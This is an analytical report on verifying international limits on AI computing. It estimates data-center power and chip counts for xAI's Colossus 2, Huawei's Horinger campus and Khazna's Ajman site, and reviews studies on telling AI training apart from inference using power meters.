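SpaceX's S-1, the registration statement it filed before selling shares to the public, contains the most precise company figures for Colossus 2. Investors could sue SpaceX over a false number in the S-1, so it is better evidence than a post by Musk. As quoted by Epoch AI, the S-1 describes the first cluster as about 110,000 GB200 processors with about 210 MW of "compute power".

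These two numbers imply 1.91 kW per processor. If each GB200 processor contained two chips, each chip would get only 0.95 kW, less than the nearly 1.2 kW that a B200 uses by itself. "Processor" in the S-1 must therefore mean a single chip.

Epoch AI's estimate for the same cluster is 239 MW of IT power, which looks like a disagreement of 14%. But the analysts assume that the S-1 counts only the AI servers, and their usual IT overhead of 1.14 accounts for the difference:

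210 MW × 1.14 = 239 MW

The later figures follow the same pattern. The S-1 describes a second cluster of 110,000 GB300 processors with 220 MW, then an expansion by at least 220,000 more with over 400 MW. These bring the running total to 430 MW and then 830 MW. Multiplying those totals by 1.14 gives the 490 MW and 946 MW in Epoch AI's timeline. Epoch AI appears to have calculated its figures from SpaceX's, so the close match doesn't test Epoch AI's estimate.

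The cooling equipment provides a fairer test. In 2025, before the S-1 came out, SemiAnalysis published an estimate of 110,000 GB200 chips after counting 119 chillers, and the filing gives the same number of chips. It also drew on at least one of Musk's posts about the site, so it may not have relied on the chillers alone. Epoch AI counted 121 chillers in September 2025 and put their capacity at 200 MW, about 16% below the 239 MW it later settled on.

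For June 2026, Epoch AI found enough cooling for about 850 MW of IT power and enough generation for about 900 MW. Both are within roughly 10% of 946 MW, much closer than its usual error factor of 1.4. However, Epoch AI already knew the size of the expansion and was checking whether SpaceX had completed it. The S-1 calls this the "next phase of expansion", and Epoch AI concluded from the cooling and the turbines that xAI had finished it by 15 June. Cleanview gives a total of roughly 550,000 chips, compared with 440,000 in the filing's three phases.

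### Why the total rose from 946 to 1,246 MW

Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2, updated on 12 August 2026, lists 946 MW of IT power and 1,112,000 H100e of computing capacity. A copy of the database from 30 November lists 1,246 MW and 1,475,000 H100e. Epoch AI does not explain the change in that copy.

Epoch AI most likely updated its estimate. In August, its timeline showed no change until February 2027, when it expected xAI to complete a third building and power to rise to 1,531 MW. The higher figure therefore can't simply be an earlier forecast whose date has arrived. The extra 300 MW is about half of the planned rise, which suggests that Epoch AI now counts part of the expansion as operational.

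The new total would require about 1,500 MW of facility power at a peak PUE of 1.2, and more at 1.4. Cleanview estimated 1.3 GW of generation at Southaven in May. xAI could therefore run everything at once only if it has added turbines since then or is taking power from TVA.

### The grid connection arrives

On 29 November 2026, Musk posted that TVA was connecting Colossus 2 at 500 kilovolts and would provide almost a gigawatt of additional power. TVA has confirmed the connection, but Skidmore reports that it did not give a capacity or specify how much power was available immediately, so Musk is the only source for the connection's size. TVA's last documented approval was for "above 100 MW", according to Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026).

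A register of large grid loads would have picked up Colossus 2 at this point, about 13 months after the first cluster started. It could also falsely indicate growth in compute. If xAI replaced 600 MW of turbine power with power from TVA, the register would show a new 600 MW load even though xAI had added no chips.

The power supply is also becoming a less reliable measure of how much computing is running now. The permanent gas plant and the TVA connection could together provide about 2.2 GW. Colossus 2 needs roughly 1.1 to 1.3 GW for 946 MW of IT power, or up to about 1.7 GW for 1,246 MW. Epoch AI's forecast of 1,531 MW would need about 1.8 to 2.1 GW, so the new supply fits the planned site better than the present one. Inspectors can treat spare capacity as a warning of growth, but they would overestimate the computing if they assumed xAI was using all of it.

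### Metering the gas

One way to fix the boundary is to include the power plant in the accounting unit and meter the gas it burns. The gas pipeline would then be a key measurement point along with the grid connection. The nuclear model allows a similar grouping, since the IAEA can combine separate sites into one material balance area.

This would require little new equipment at Colossus 1, where MLGW already bills xAI for both gas and electricity. The Colossus 2 building had only a small domestic gas line in 2025, so the relevant meter is at the power plant in Southaven.

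To convert gas into electricity, an inspector needs the plant's heat rate, the amount of fuel energy it burns for each unit of electricity:

electricity generated = energy in the gas ÷ heat rate

A reasonable assumption for turbines like these is 10 million British thermal units (Btu) per megawatt-hour, which corresponds to an efficiency of 34%. Generating 946 MW for a whole day would then take:

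946 MW × 24 hours × 10 million Btu per MWh = 227 billion Btu

This is about 220 million cubic feet of gas a day for the computing equipment alone. With cooling and other facility loads, the daily total would be roughly 260 million cubic feet at a peak PUE of 1.2, or 310 million at 1.4, so gas bills would clearly distinguish the facility from a warehouse.

The inspector would have to work backward from gas use to IT power without knowing the exact heat rate or peak PUE. Suppose the gas meter shows 272 billion Btu on a day of full load, the amount that 946 MW of IT power requires at a peak PUE of 1.2. The table shows the IT power the inspector would calculate under different assumptions.

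| Heat rate (million Btu per MWh) | Peak PUE of 1.2 | Peak PUE of 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1,050 MW | 900 MW |
| 10 | 946 MW | 810 MW |
| 11 | 860 MW | 740 MW |

The estimates range from 740 to 1,050 MW. That range is narrower than Epoch AI's usual margin of error, and the estimates are much better than half a megawatt. On a day when the chips were only partly busy, the calculation would give the power they used rather than their capacity.

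The heat rate also changes when an operator replaces its turbines, as xAI is doing now. If the new plant needed 9 million Btu per megawatt-hour and the old one needed 11 million, the same gas would produce 22% more electricity. An inspector who kept using the old heat rate would miss an expansion of that size.

Electricity meters on the private lines would avoid this problem, because they measure the power after generation. The gas meter would still be a useful check on them. If the plant burned enough gas to generate more electricity than the line meters recorded, it might be feeding an undeclared cable. This check is similar to the balance of unaccounted-for material in a nuclear plant and has the same weakness at large scale. A 10% error in the heat rate at Colossus 2 amounts to about 110 MW, enough for some 46,000 B200 chips and their cooling. Inspectors could reduce the error by measuring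 the heat rate of each turbine in operation.

They would also need to know every route by which gas or power enters or leaves the unit. The pipeline meter in Southaven would not measure gas used by the two turbines that Reuters could not locate, unless they shared the same gas supply. If the TVA connection allows power to flow outwards, some of the gas would produce electricity for other customers, and a meter that records flow in both directions would show how much power left the unit.

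The parties would still have to decide which buildings the plant serves. The NAACP's complaint labels the building just south of Colossus 2 as a separate data center, Colossus 3, which is in Mississippi. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) reports that Musk announced two more data centers in late October. If the Southaven plant powered all of these data centers, the gas reading would give their combined total, and inspectors would need a meter on each building to divide it.

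### More sites with their own power

xAI's approach is spreading. Reuters reported in July 2026 that there were "scores" of off-grid power plants for data centers proposed or under construction across the United States. That is not an exact count, and it includes proposals that may never go ahead. Cleanview describes xAI's as the first major project of this kind and explains the appeal. xAI built its first data center in four months, while a grid connection takes more than five years in some markets.

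Other AI companies are buying generators before they have sites ready to use them. According to Cybernews' *SpaceX and Anthropic are turning to gas to power AI* (2026), Anthropic took over orders for 1.7 GW of gas generators in September 2026 for about $3.4 billion. Wittenberg reports that SpaceX has promised to develop 1.2 GW of its own power for every additional data center.

SpaceX's largest plan is in Texas, where it applied for an air permit for about 4.3 GW of gas-powered fuel cells at its Starbase site, according to Reuters' *SpaceX to use Bloom fuel cells for Texas AI data center*. At a peak PUE of 1.4, this would support about 3.1 GW of IT power, two and a half times Epoch AI's latest figure for Colossus 2. Mississippi required no such application for the temporary turbines in Southaven, so a search of permit files in 2025 would not have found them.

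## Huawei Horinger and Khazna Ajman: campuses with fewer public records

Much of what outsiders know about the American campuses comes from public records and from photographs taken from planes and drones. A treaty would also have to work in countries where officials publish less and outsiders can't fly over a site. Koopmanschap and Barten note that satellite surveillance needs no cooperation from the country being observed, whereas aerial photography needs access to its airspace and power monitoring needs help from its utilities.

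Huawei's campus at Horinger, in the Chinese region of Inner Mongolia, shows how much analysts can learn from satellite images when there are few other records. At a smaller project in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, analysts can use such images to check a company's announcements.

### Three zones at Horinger

Huawei, China's leading maker of AI chips, began clearing land in three zones at Horinger in October 2023. Epoch AI estimates that the campus has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100e, as of its 6 November 2026 update. This excludes the North Zone, which lacks the cooling for AI work. The West and South zones together have 7% of Colossus 2's computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

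| Building | Zone | Counted as operational from | Evidence | IT power added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | West | 11 June 2025 | Finished structure, moving fans | 42 MW |
| 4 | South | 12 May 2026 | Finished structure, moving fans, parked cars | 45 MW |
| 5 | South | 18 August 2026 | Finished structure, moving fans | 83 MW |
| 2 | West | 22 December 2026 | Local government notice, plus three months | 46 MW (forecast) |
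| 6 | South | 17 February 2028 | Pace of earlier buildings | 135 MW (forecast) |

### Fans, vapour and parked cars

All three running buildings had moving fans on their cooling towers. A satellite camera records each colour at a slightly different moment, so a turning blade leaves coloured smears. The smears show that the cooling plant was running when the satellite passed, but not how much heat it was removing, because, as FAS points out, an image doesn't reveal fan speed. An operator might also be testing the plant before the chips arrive.

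Water vapour also helped show which towers were running. On 5 March 2026, it had condensed above some of Building 1's towers, so they were probably still running. Building 4 had towers by then but no visible vapour, and a crane stood over it, so Epoch AI did not yet count it as fully operational. Moist air from a cooling tower forms a visible plume more readily in the cold, so the absence of a plume is weaker evidence in August than in March that a tower is idle.

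By 12 May, cars were parked in front of Building 4. FAS gives vehicles little weight as a sign of activity, since they show only that staff are probably on site. Epoch AI used the cars as evidence only alongside the moving fans and the finished structure.

Even when the signs agree, they show only that operation started between two images. Building 5 still needed some work on 12 May and had moving fans on 18 August. It holds about 40,000 H100e, nearly half of the campus's computing capacity, and could have started at any time in those 14 weeks. The equivalent gap at Abilene was six weeks, because Oracle told investors about the handover.

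Chinese authorities do publish some records of individual buildings. A local government announced that the "completion acceptance filing" for Building 2 was done around 23 September 2026. Epoch AI infers that the structure was finished and allows three more months for Huawei to install the servers. Like the Texas filing for Building 3 at Abilene, the notice is good evidence about construction but poor evidence about chips.

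The three months are a guess that fits Building 1 better than Building 4. Building 1 was structurally complete on 24 February 2025 and running by 11 June, three and a half months later. Building 4 also looked complete in February 2025, apart from several cooling towers, but did not reach full operation until spring 2026. If Huawei is short of chips or cooling equipment, Building 2 could stand empty well into 2027.

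### Empty racks

Satellite images also can't show how many racks inside a building contain servers. Epoch AI's chip estimates use a reported 76% occupancy rate for the whole Horinger New Area. This development zone has 62 computing centres, according to The Next Web's *Inner Mongolia signs $27bn of AI computing projects*, and Huawei's own rate could be much higher or lower than the average.

If every rack at Huawei's campus were full, the estimate would rise from 81,000 to about 107,000 H100e. If half were full, it would fall to about 53,000.

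The 76% rate probably affects the power estimate too. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips*, an article about Epoch AI's study of the campus, gives a capacity of 286 MW for the four buildings with dense cooling. Taking 76% of that gives 217 MW, close to the 216 MW that Epoch AI forecasts once Building 2 is running. If Epoch AI reduced both its computing and power estimates by this rate, empty racks do not explain Horinger's low computing capacity per megawatt, and its older Huawei chips are the likelier reason.

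Xataka also reports two cross-checks, a substation of 304 MW and backup generators totalling 230 MW. Both are within about 20% of the 286 MW, which supports that figure for the size of the plant. Neither shows how many racks are installed, because Huawei would build the same substation for a hall it planned to fill later.

Thermal images could narrow the range. FAS suggests using HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026 that can detect heat at 3.5-metre resolution. But a full hall at half load gives off about as much heat as a half-full hall at full load, so an inspector would still have to go inside to tell them apart.

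### Steelwork at Ajman

Khazna Data Centers announced its Ajman project in October 2024. The company planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. FAS did not estimate the capacity independently, but compared Khazna's account of the construction with satellite images.

The first claim was accurate. Khazna announced on 15 October 2024 that it had broken ground, and a free, low-resolution (10-metre) image from the day before shows the outline of the site and a strip of disturbed earth.

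On 21 April 2025, a Khazna press release reported that the "steel structures" were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations and large stretches of bare ground to the east. Construction could have advanced in the 18 days before the press release, but later images show foundation work continuing in late May and June. By 22 August the steelwork was at best nearly complete, and the eastern end of the building still had none. FAS concedes that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but in the ordinary sense of the term, the claim was at least four months early.

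Khazna's opening date also moved. The company first promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, but in April 2025 it expected to finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026. That is 26 months after the announcement, within the 18 to 30 months that FAS gives as normal for a data center.

An inspector could therefore use images to challenge a declaration about construction without the host country's help. But Khazna exaggerated its progress, and a party to an agreement that limits computing would be more likely to understate its progress. The Ajman case doesn't show whether outsiders would notice a site that was further along than its owner admitted.

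The electrical boundary is harder to trace because substations in the UAE, as in China, are often indoors. An analyst then can't count the transformers or compare their size, which FAS could do at Colossus 1. FAS says the UAE's substations may be indoors partly to protect the equipment from the heat. At Ajman, a power station belonging to the local utility stands under a white roof just northwest of the site. It might supply the data center or only its neighbours. FAS warns that electrical equipment beside a data hall sometimes has no connection to it.

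### What outsiders lose without permits

The permit files for Abilene showed Crusoe's plans for more turbines before it had built them. For Horinger, Epoch AI cites a report of a second phase that could bring the campus to 50 buildings, but has not confirmed it. Its forecast for Building 6 combines the two years that earlier buildings took with an estimate of 550 days for a similar Huawei building in Wuhu. Epoch AI also assumes that Huawei will install the Ascend 950DT, a chip that is not yet widely available. Building 6 makes up 38% of the IT power that Epoch AI projects for 2028, so the projection could easily be wrong by a third.

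Generators are less of a problem because they stand outdoors, where an analyst can count them. But without the ratings in an air permit, the analyst has to assume a typical rating for each generator, and any error in that assumption is multiplied by the number of generators.

Ownership is the hardest fact to establish when public records are scarce, because images cannot show it. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another campus in Inner Mongolia, with 221 MW of IT power and 123,000 H100e. It is larger than Horinger, but Epoch AI says only that its chips "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. If an agreement limited each company's computing, outsiders would not know whose total should include this campus.

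Uncertain ownership also makes it harder to define the campus's boundaries. Baxtel's *Huawei*, an entry in a commercial directory, lists a data center named AgBank 0.31 miles (500 metres) from Huawei's site. Huawei's own campus is split into three zones. An analyst therefore can't tell from distance alone which buildings belong together, and can group them by owner only if the owners are made public.

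What Chinese authorities do publish is mostly regional totals. As of May 2026, according to China Daily, the Horinger Data Center Cluster had 273,000 petaflops of "intelligent" computing power, meaning computing for AI. A petaflop is 10^15 operations per second. The cluster includes data center parks in both Hohhot, where Huawei's campus is, and Ulanqab. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's campus in the same month was 41,000 H100e:

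41,000 × 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second = about 81,000 petaflops

That would be 30% of the official total. But the H100e measure uses 8-bit operations, and chips like these run only about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic. If the officials counted 16-bit operations, Huawei's share would be about 15%. The regional total can't confirm the figure for a single campus, because the choice of arithmetic alone can change the comparison by a factor of two.

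### What a declaration and an inspection would have to supply

Someone with access could easily fill most of these gaps. The table lists what a declaration for Horinger would have to contain and how inspectors could check it.

| Missing information | In the declaration | Check on site |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Coordinates of every building in the three zones, and a wiring diagram | Trace the cables from the substation |
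| Chips | Number and model in each building | Open a random sample of racks |
| Power | Ratings of the substation and generators | Read the nameplates and meters |
| Control | Owner, operator and main users | Compare contracts and purchase records |
| Growth | Planned buildings and starting dates | Return visits, with satellite images in between |

Inspectors could replace the assumed 76% with a measurement by opening a random sample of racks. If they opened 100 and found servers in 76, they could be 95% confident that the true rate was between about 68% and 84%. For Huawei's campus, that would mean roughly 72,000 to 90,000 H100e if the other assumptions were right. Opening 400 racks would halve the margin of error. Inspectors would also see the chip model, which Xataka reports that Epoch AI inferred from Huawei's sales.

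The North Zone would need a visit too, even though nobody claims it houses AI chips. A party might refuse the visit. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that a duty to declare every medium or large data center could cover highly sensitive ones, such as those that run a government's classified networks. As a compromise, inspectors could stay out of such buildings and watch by satellite for new cooling equipment, which Huawei would probably need before filling them with AI servers. This would not catch a small AI cluster that the existing cooling could handle.

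The same work proposes that inspectors count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to make sure none leave. This would keep the count up to date between visits, but it would not cover any campus the party had not declared.

### How small a site can escape notice

Two published estimates of the smallest data center outsiders can expect to find differ tenfold. Epoch AI says data centers using less than 100 MW are harder to find and may together consume a significant amount of power. Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at 10 MW.

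The 100 MW figure describes the limits of a search that starts mostly from announcements and news reports. A 50 MW campus may be clearly visible in an image that Epoch AI's analysts had no reason to look at. The 10 MW figure describes whether an image is enough to tell a data center from other buildings.

That figure comes from a single source, an image classifier that Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, posted online in 2025. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it recognised every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed the only four below, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. The sample contained nothing between 3.2 and 10 MW, so the classifier's limit could be anywhere in that gap. Koopmanschap and Barten say the result shows that detection is possible at 10 MW but does not establish the smallest detectable size.

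They also give a physical reason for a limit of roughly this size. A site with 10,000 H100s fits in a building of about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers. Only 3% of American commercial buildings under about 18,500 square metres have them. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or hotel, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

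Recognizing a data center in an image is much easier than finding a hidden one in a large country. Suppose a classifier caught every data center above 10 MW but wrongly flagged one ordinary building in 1,000. A search of ten million buildings would produce 10,000 false alarms, about 20 times the estimated number of data centers of that size worldwide. FAS likewise considers satellite images poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch. An intelligence agency with more images and analysts could detect sites much closer to 10 MW than Epoch AI does, but it would need other leads to narrow the search.

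The same power limit also allows different amounts of computing, depending on the chips. A 10 MW site would hold about 12,000 H100e at Abilene's ratio and 4,800 at Horinger's. A country with less efficient chips would therefore need more sites to hide the same capacity, or larger ones that are easier to see.

All of this assumes that nobody is trying to conceal the site. If someone is, Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e can't be ruled out, although they expect the upper end to be difficult. Horinger, at 81,000 H100e, falls inside that range. Koopmanschap and Barten derive a rough ceiling from chip records, which show no known owner for on the order of a million AI chips worldwide. Without permits, such records may give a better upper limit on the size of a secret cluster than images do.

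### The gigawatt site attributed to Z.ai

On 20 July 2026, Bloomberg reported that Z.ai, a Chinese AI developer formerly called Zhipu, had finished a 1 GW data center that uses only Chinese chips. Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up 1GW AI data center built entirely on Chinese chips* notes that the report had a single unnamed source, who said Z.ai had switched on part of the site but did not name the chip supplier. Chang (2026) reported the next day, in *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, that the company's share price jumped on the news.

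None of the reports examined here gives a location for Zhipu's data center. The South Korean report *중국 AI 기업 즈푸, 자국산 반도체로 데이터센터 완공*, from SBS, states that the location and cost were not public. It is unclear whether outsiders have since matched the story to a building. A completed gigawatt campus would be ten times Epoch AI's 100 MW and should be obvious to anyone who looked in the right place.

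The number of chips is also uncertain. SBS reports that the site uses more than 10,000 Chinese chips, while Tom's Hardware reports that Z.ai is building or operating several clusters of more than 10,000 chips each. At Horinger's average of about 1.5 kW per chip, 10,000 chips need only 15 MW. A full gigawatt of IT power at Horinger's ratio would provide about 480,000 H100e. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates 2.8 million H100e for the entire country, about six times as much, but claims confidence in that total only to within an order of magnitude.

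The gigawatt therefore more likely refers to the power supply or the planned size, with most of the racks empty in July. The figure could also be a total for several clusters in different places, in which case there is no single gigawatt campus to find in satellite images.

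## What a power meter at the boundary can reveal: three experiments

Satellite images can show that a campus is running, but not whether its chips are training a new model or running a finished one to answer users' requests (inference). Verifying an agreement that limits training requires telling the two apart. A meter on the power supply might help, because a large training run makes a site's power draw rise and fall about once a second, and inference normally doesn't.

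Three teams tested versions of this idea in 2026. One put a probe on the supply cables of a single chip, another read the sensors inside the chips, and the third simulated the power draw of a whole facility. The simulation is the most relevant to using the campus as an accounting unit, because it is the only one of the three in which the meter would sit at the boundary. Mauricio Baker and Gabriel Kulp, who each co-wrote one of the studies, had argued for this kind of measurement in 2025, so the evidence isn't entirely independent of the proposal.

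### Why training has a rhythm

In a large training run, thousands of chips work on the same model at once. In each step, every chip processes its own share of the data and calculates how the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) should change. The chips then exchange these results over the network before they start the next step. They draw a lot of power while they calculate and less while they communicate.

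*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) takes its figures for this cycle from published measurements. Calculation fills 55% to 80% of each step, and power then drops by about 30%. If one training run used all 103 MW of IT power in a building at Stargate Abilene, the building's draw would fall by roughly 31 MW and recover about once a second. A run across all eight buildings would swing the draw by nearly 250 MW. Because the chips work in sync, the change travels through the site's power equipment to the substation and the grid interconnection, according to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), a paper on data centers and the grid.

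Inference has busy and quiet moments too, but different servers have them at different times. Users' requests arrive irregularly, and a server adds new requests and drops finished ones at every step, so the power it draws has no steady cycle. Across a campus, these variations mostly cancel out:

swing of N chips in step = N × swing of one chip

typical swing of N independent chips = about √N × swing of one chip

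When the power draw of 10,000 chips varies in sync, the combined swing is 10,000 times that of a single chip, compared with only about 100 times when the chips vary independently. Vercellino, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles*, cite a study of cloud data centers that is consistent with this. Training left only about 3% of the power capacity spare because the chips peaked together, while inference left about 21%.

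Dominion, the utility that serves the data centers of Northern Virginia, has recorded a similar rhythm from the grid side. *Which Data-Center Load Models Can Be Trusted?* (Cheerla, 2026) reviews a year of Dominion's measurements, which show a load that rose and fell at about 0.40 hertz (Hz), or once every 2.5 seconds. Engineers at first mistook this for a grid stability problem. Cheerla attributes the rhythm to computing work but does not confirm that the work was training.

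### Measurements at the chip

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 chip. They sampled the current ten million times a second (10 MHz) and made 930 five-second recordings. The chip was training AI models in 510 of them, running inference in 170, and doing non-AI work or sitting idle in 250. The recordings covered 17 AI models and 25 non-AI workloads.

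Gargiulo and Kulp's software first detects whether the chip is doing AI work, and then whether that work is training or inference. It was right 97% of the time on AI models they had left out when they built it. The clearest sign of training came at the end of a step, when the chip updates the model's weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the chip draws less power than during the calculation.

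This signal differs from the rhythm of a campus because a single chip doesn't have to wait for others. When Kimpson and colleagues trained a model on one A100, an older Nvidia chip, it drew about 370 watts, and the training cycle changed that by only a few watts. The H200 result also depends on much faster sampling than a facility meter would normally provide. Gargiulo and Kulp could discard all but one sample in 256 with little loss of accuracy, but that still leaves about 39,000 samples a second. An inspector would need access to the cables of every chip being examined.

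Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used sensors that Nvidia already builds into its chips. Once a second, they read nine values, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed. They collected 1,404 runs, totalling about 117 chip-hours, on nine chip models, from a laptop part to the B200. Their classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of 30-second windows as training or not training. On a chip model missing from its training data, it was right at least 99.4% of the time for undisguised work.

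One reading a second is enough here because the classifier combines nine signals from each chip and does not rely on the rhythm alone. But the readings are hard to trust because the operator's own software handles them. Rahman and Tajdari say their result depends on hardware that prevents tampering, and they leave how to build it as an open problem.

The classifier's false-positive rate was 3.06%. In an Abilene building with 50,000 chips running only inference, it would wrongly flag about 1,500 of them at any moment. An inspector would have to track the share of flagged chips over time and ignore isolated alarms.

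*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tests another approach, suited to an agreement based on declarations. The inspector first records the current while a chip does its declared work, and later flags anything that looks different. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, the method flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained training, and it raised one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the first recording has to be complete. When Kimpson left out the periods in which the chip was idle, the monitor was in alarm for almost all of the chip's later idle time. The test also used only one small model, so it doesn't show how often an inspector would need new recordings at a company that changes its software every week.

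### A simulated facility

Kimpson and colleagues had no power data from a real facility, so they generated five-minute traces with a mathematical model. In each trace, one large job takes 90% of the workload's peak power. Four small training runs and four fine-tuning jobs, which adjust finished models, share the other 10%. The detector is used to classify the large job as either training or inference.

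A detector that looks for one fixed frequency does badly at this, because the rhythm of a real run drifts. An overheating chip or a congested network link can slow every step for seconds or hours. Kimpson and colleagues therefore borrowed a method for following a drifting tone from passive sonar and from searches for gravitational waves. It cuts the trace into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power oscillates at every frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 Hz, compared with the middle of the range of strengths in that frame:

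contrast = ln(strength at one frequency ÷ median strength in the frame)

The method then picks one frequency in each frame so as to get the highest possible score:

score = (sum of the contrasts − sum of the jumps) ÷ number of frames

A jump is the change in frequency from one frame to the next, measured in steps of a sixteenth of a hertz. Subtracting the jumps favours a slow-moving tone, such as a training rhythm, over random peaks across the band. The detector reports training if the score is above a threshold that only 1% of the inference traces exceed.

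It found every training run when the rhythm was steady or drifted moderately, and 96% of them at the largest drift tested. The better of two fixed-frequency methods found 98% of runs with a steady rhythm, but only 59% once the rhythm drifted by 0.1 Hz.

A day contains 288 five-minute windows, so a false-alarm rate of 1% per window would produce about three false alarms a day at a compliant site, and more than 270 across the 96 sites in Epoch AI's database. Inspectors can avoid most of these by adding up the evidence over a longer period. Kimpson and colleagues tested such a rule on 2,000 simulated days without a large training run, and it raised three false alarms.

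All three studies also found that deliberate disguise can lower the detection rate, generally at a cost in lost computing.

### Would it work on a gigawatt campus?

The result rests on simulated data. The training cycle comes from published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues designed the inference load from descriptions of how servers schedule requests and did not check it against measured power. They plan to repeat the work with many real chips and an external meter, but do not yet have the equipment.

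Vercellino and colleagues have published measurements that could replace part of the simulation. They recorded the power used by Nvidia H100 servers every tenth of a second during training and inference, with up to 64 chips in one training job. But they took the readings from sensors in the servers and used a model to scale them up to a whole facility, so their data do not show what a meter at the grid connection would record.

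The assumed share of power that goes to one job is also doubtful. A campus may have several tenants, each with its own training runs and customers. Suppose one Abilene building trains a model while the other seven run inference. The 31 MW swing would be about a fifth of that building's full load of 147 MW, but less than 3% of the campus's 1,176 MW.

A smaller share may matter less than these percentages suggest. Kimpson and colleagues reduced the largest run's share to as little as 20%, and their detector still flagged every trace. However, the freed power went to smaller training and fine-tuning jobs, which have their own rhythms. In a separate test with other classifiers, they detected nearly every run that shared its meter equally with unrelated work. They also modeled all inference as a single server, which is noisier than a real campus, where the variations of many servers would partly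 cancel. The method might therefore find a run that uses a modest part of a campus, but the simulations don't show how small that part could be.

With two training runs of similar size, the meter might show two rhythms or a blend of them. The inspector would have to decide how many runs there were and whether either was above a limit, because the detector can only show that a rhythm is present.

The detector also looks only for training steps that last between about 0.6 and 3.3 seconds. The length of a step depends on the size of the model, the amount of data per step and the hardware, so an agreement would need a search range that covers the step lengths of the runs it limits. With longer frames, the detector could search for longer steps.

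### How fast the meter must be

The meter has to take at least two readings a second, each averaging the power over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection in the simulation fell to 33%. Averaging over a full second had almost the same effect, because a one-second average of a one-second cycle hardly changes.

A billing meter can be slower because it only has to total the energy a customer uses. If it stored a total every 15 minutes, each reading would combine about 900 training cycles. The few standard meters that Baker and colleagues thought might be enough for a data center could therefore measure its energy use, but could not detect training from the rhythm of its power draw.

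Faster instruments are already in use on the grid. Cheerla describes recorders called phasor measurement units, which report 30 or 60 times a second, and Dominion used such measurements to find the 0.40 Hz rhythm. Meter speed is therefore a small obstacle. An inspectorate would need its own instrument, or a secure feed from the utility's instrument, and the right to keep readings that reveal much more about a company's work than its electricity bill does.

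### Batteries, turbines and smoothed loads

Grid operators don't want a load that swings by hundreds of megawatts every second. Southern Company, a utility group in the southeastern United States, limits these swings to 10 MW at the point of connection for frequencies between 0.1 and 5 Hz, according to Cheerla. A campus-wide training run at Abilene would have to remove most of its 250 MW swing to meet that limit. *EasyRider* (2026), a paper on power supplies for training, reports that some new data center projects have failed to get approval because of such instability.

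Companies therefore have good reason to smooth their loads, and they can do it in several places. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) puts storage at the edge of the site, using batteries for slow changes and, for quick ones, supercapacitors, which store less energy but respond faster. *EasyRider* puts storage in the rack, where it stretches millisecond changes in power to 30 seconds or more. A one-second rhythm should almost disappear on the grid side of such a rack. *Grid Integration of AI Data Centers* (2026), a review of storage methods, describes Nvidia software that keeps chips drawing power for a while as a job winds down.

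How much of the rhythm remains visible depends on the equipment. In the simulation, a supply path that removed half of the swing near the training frequency made almost no difference to detection, but one that removed 90% or more, at frequencies of 1.0 to 1.2 Hz, cut detection to between 45% and 63%. Kimpson and colleagues did not simulate storage that flattens the whole load, which they accept would erase the signal. *Communication Delay Robust Control of BESS for AI Training Load Smoothing* (2026) describes high-performance smoothing with batteries as an open problem, so many sites may still have a visible rhythm. It will probably fade as the equipment improves and more utilities set limits. An inspector could not take a smooth load as proof that a campus was not training, or a large battery as a sign of cheating.

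When turbines and batteries supply all of a campus's power, as they did at xAI's Colossus 2, the rhythm never reaches the grid connection. When turbines and the grid supply a campus together, the utility's readings are also harder to interpret. Cheerla notes that a drop in computing and a switch to backup power can look identical at the point of connection.

To get around the smoothing, Kimpson and colleagues suggest putting a meter between the storage and the chips, where the load still has its regular swings. A meter on the storage itself would also work, because a battery that evens out a one-second cycle has to charge and discharge once a second. If the storage is inside the racks, the inspector has to measure there too, which loses much of the advantage of measuring at the boundary.

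### Other loads with a rhythm

The detector finds a regular power cycle, which can have causes other than training. Kimpson and colleagues tested three classifiers on five loads that were not real training but had similar power cycles. These included a non-AI program, a faulty power controller and inference requests that arrived in a regular pattern. Every classifier labelled at least 97% of the traces as training.

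Honest operators could produce some of these patterns. Servers that only read users' prompts may draw power in a steady cycle when demand is high, and so may servers running a finished model over a large set of test questions. Electrical equipment can also oscillate. Dominion traced a roughly two-hour oscillation of about 14.7 Hz to a data center's battery-backed power supplies. That frequency is far outside the detector's band, but the 0.40 Hz rhythm is inside it.

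Gravitational-wave researchers list the tones their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches one. Inspectors could make a similar list for each campus, although they would first need access to its equipment. An alarm from the meter would then be a reason to ask the operator for an explanation or to visit, but would not by itself be evidence of a violation.

### Measuring the amount of computing

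Many agreements would permit some training and limit its size. The rhythm doesn't show how much computing a run has used, so an inspector might turn to the total energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, work out how much that total can reveal. In simplified form:

metered energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

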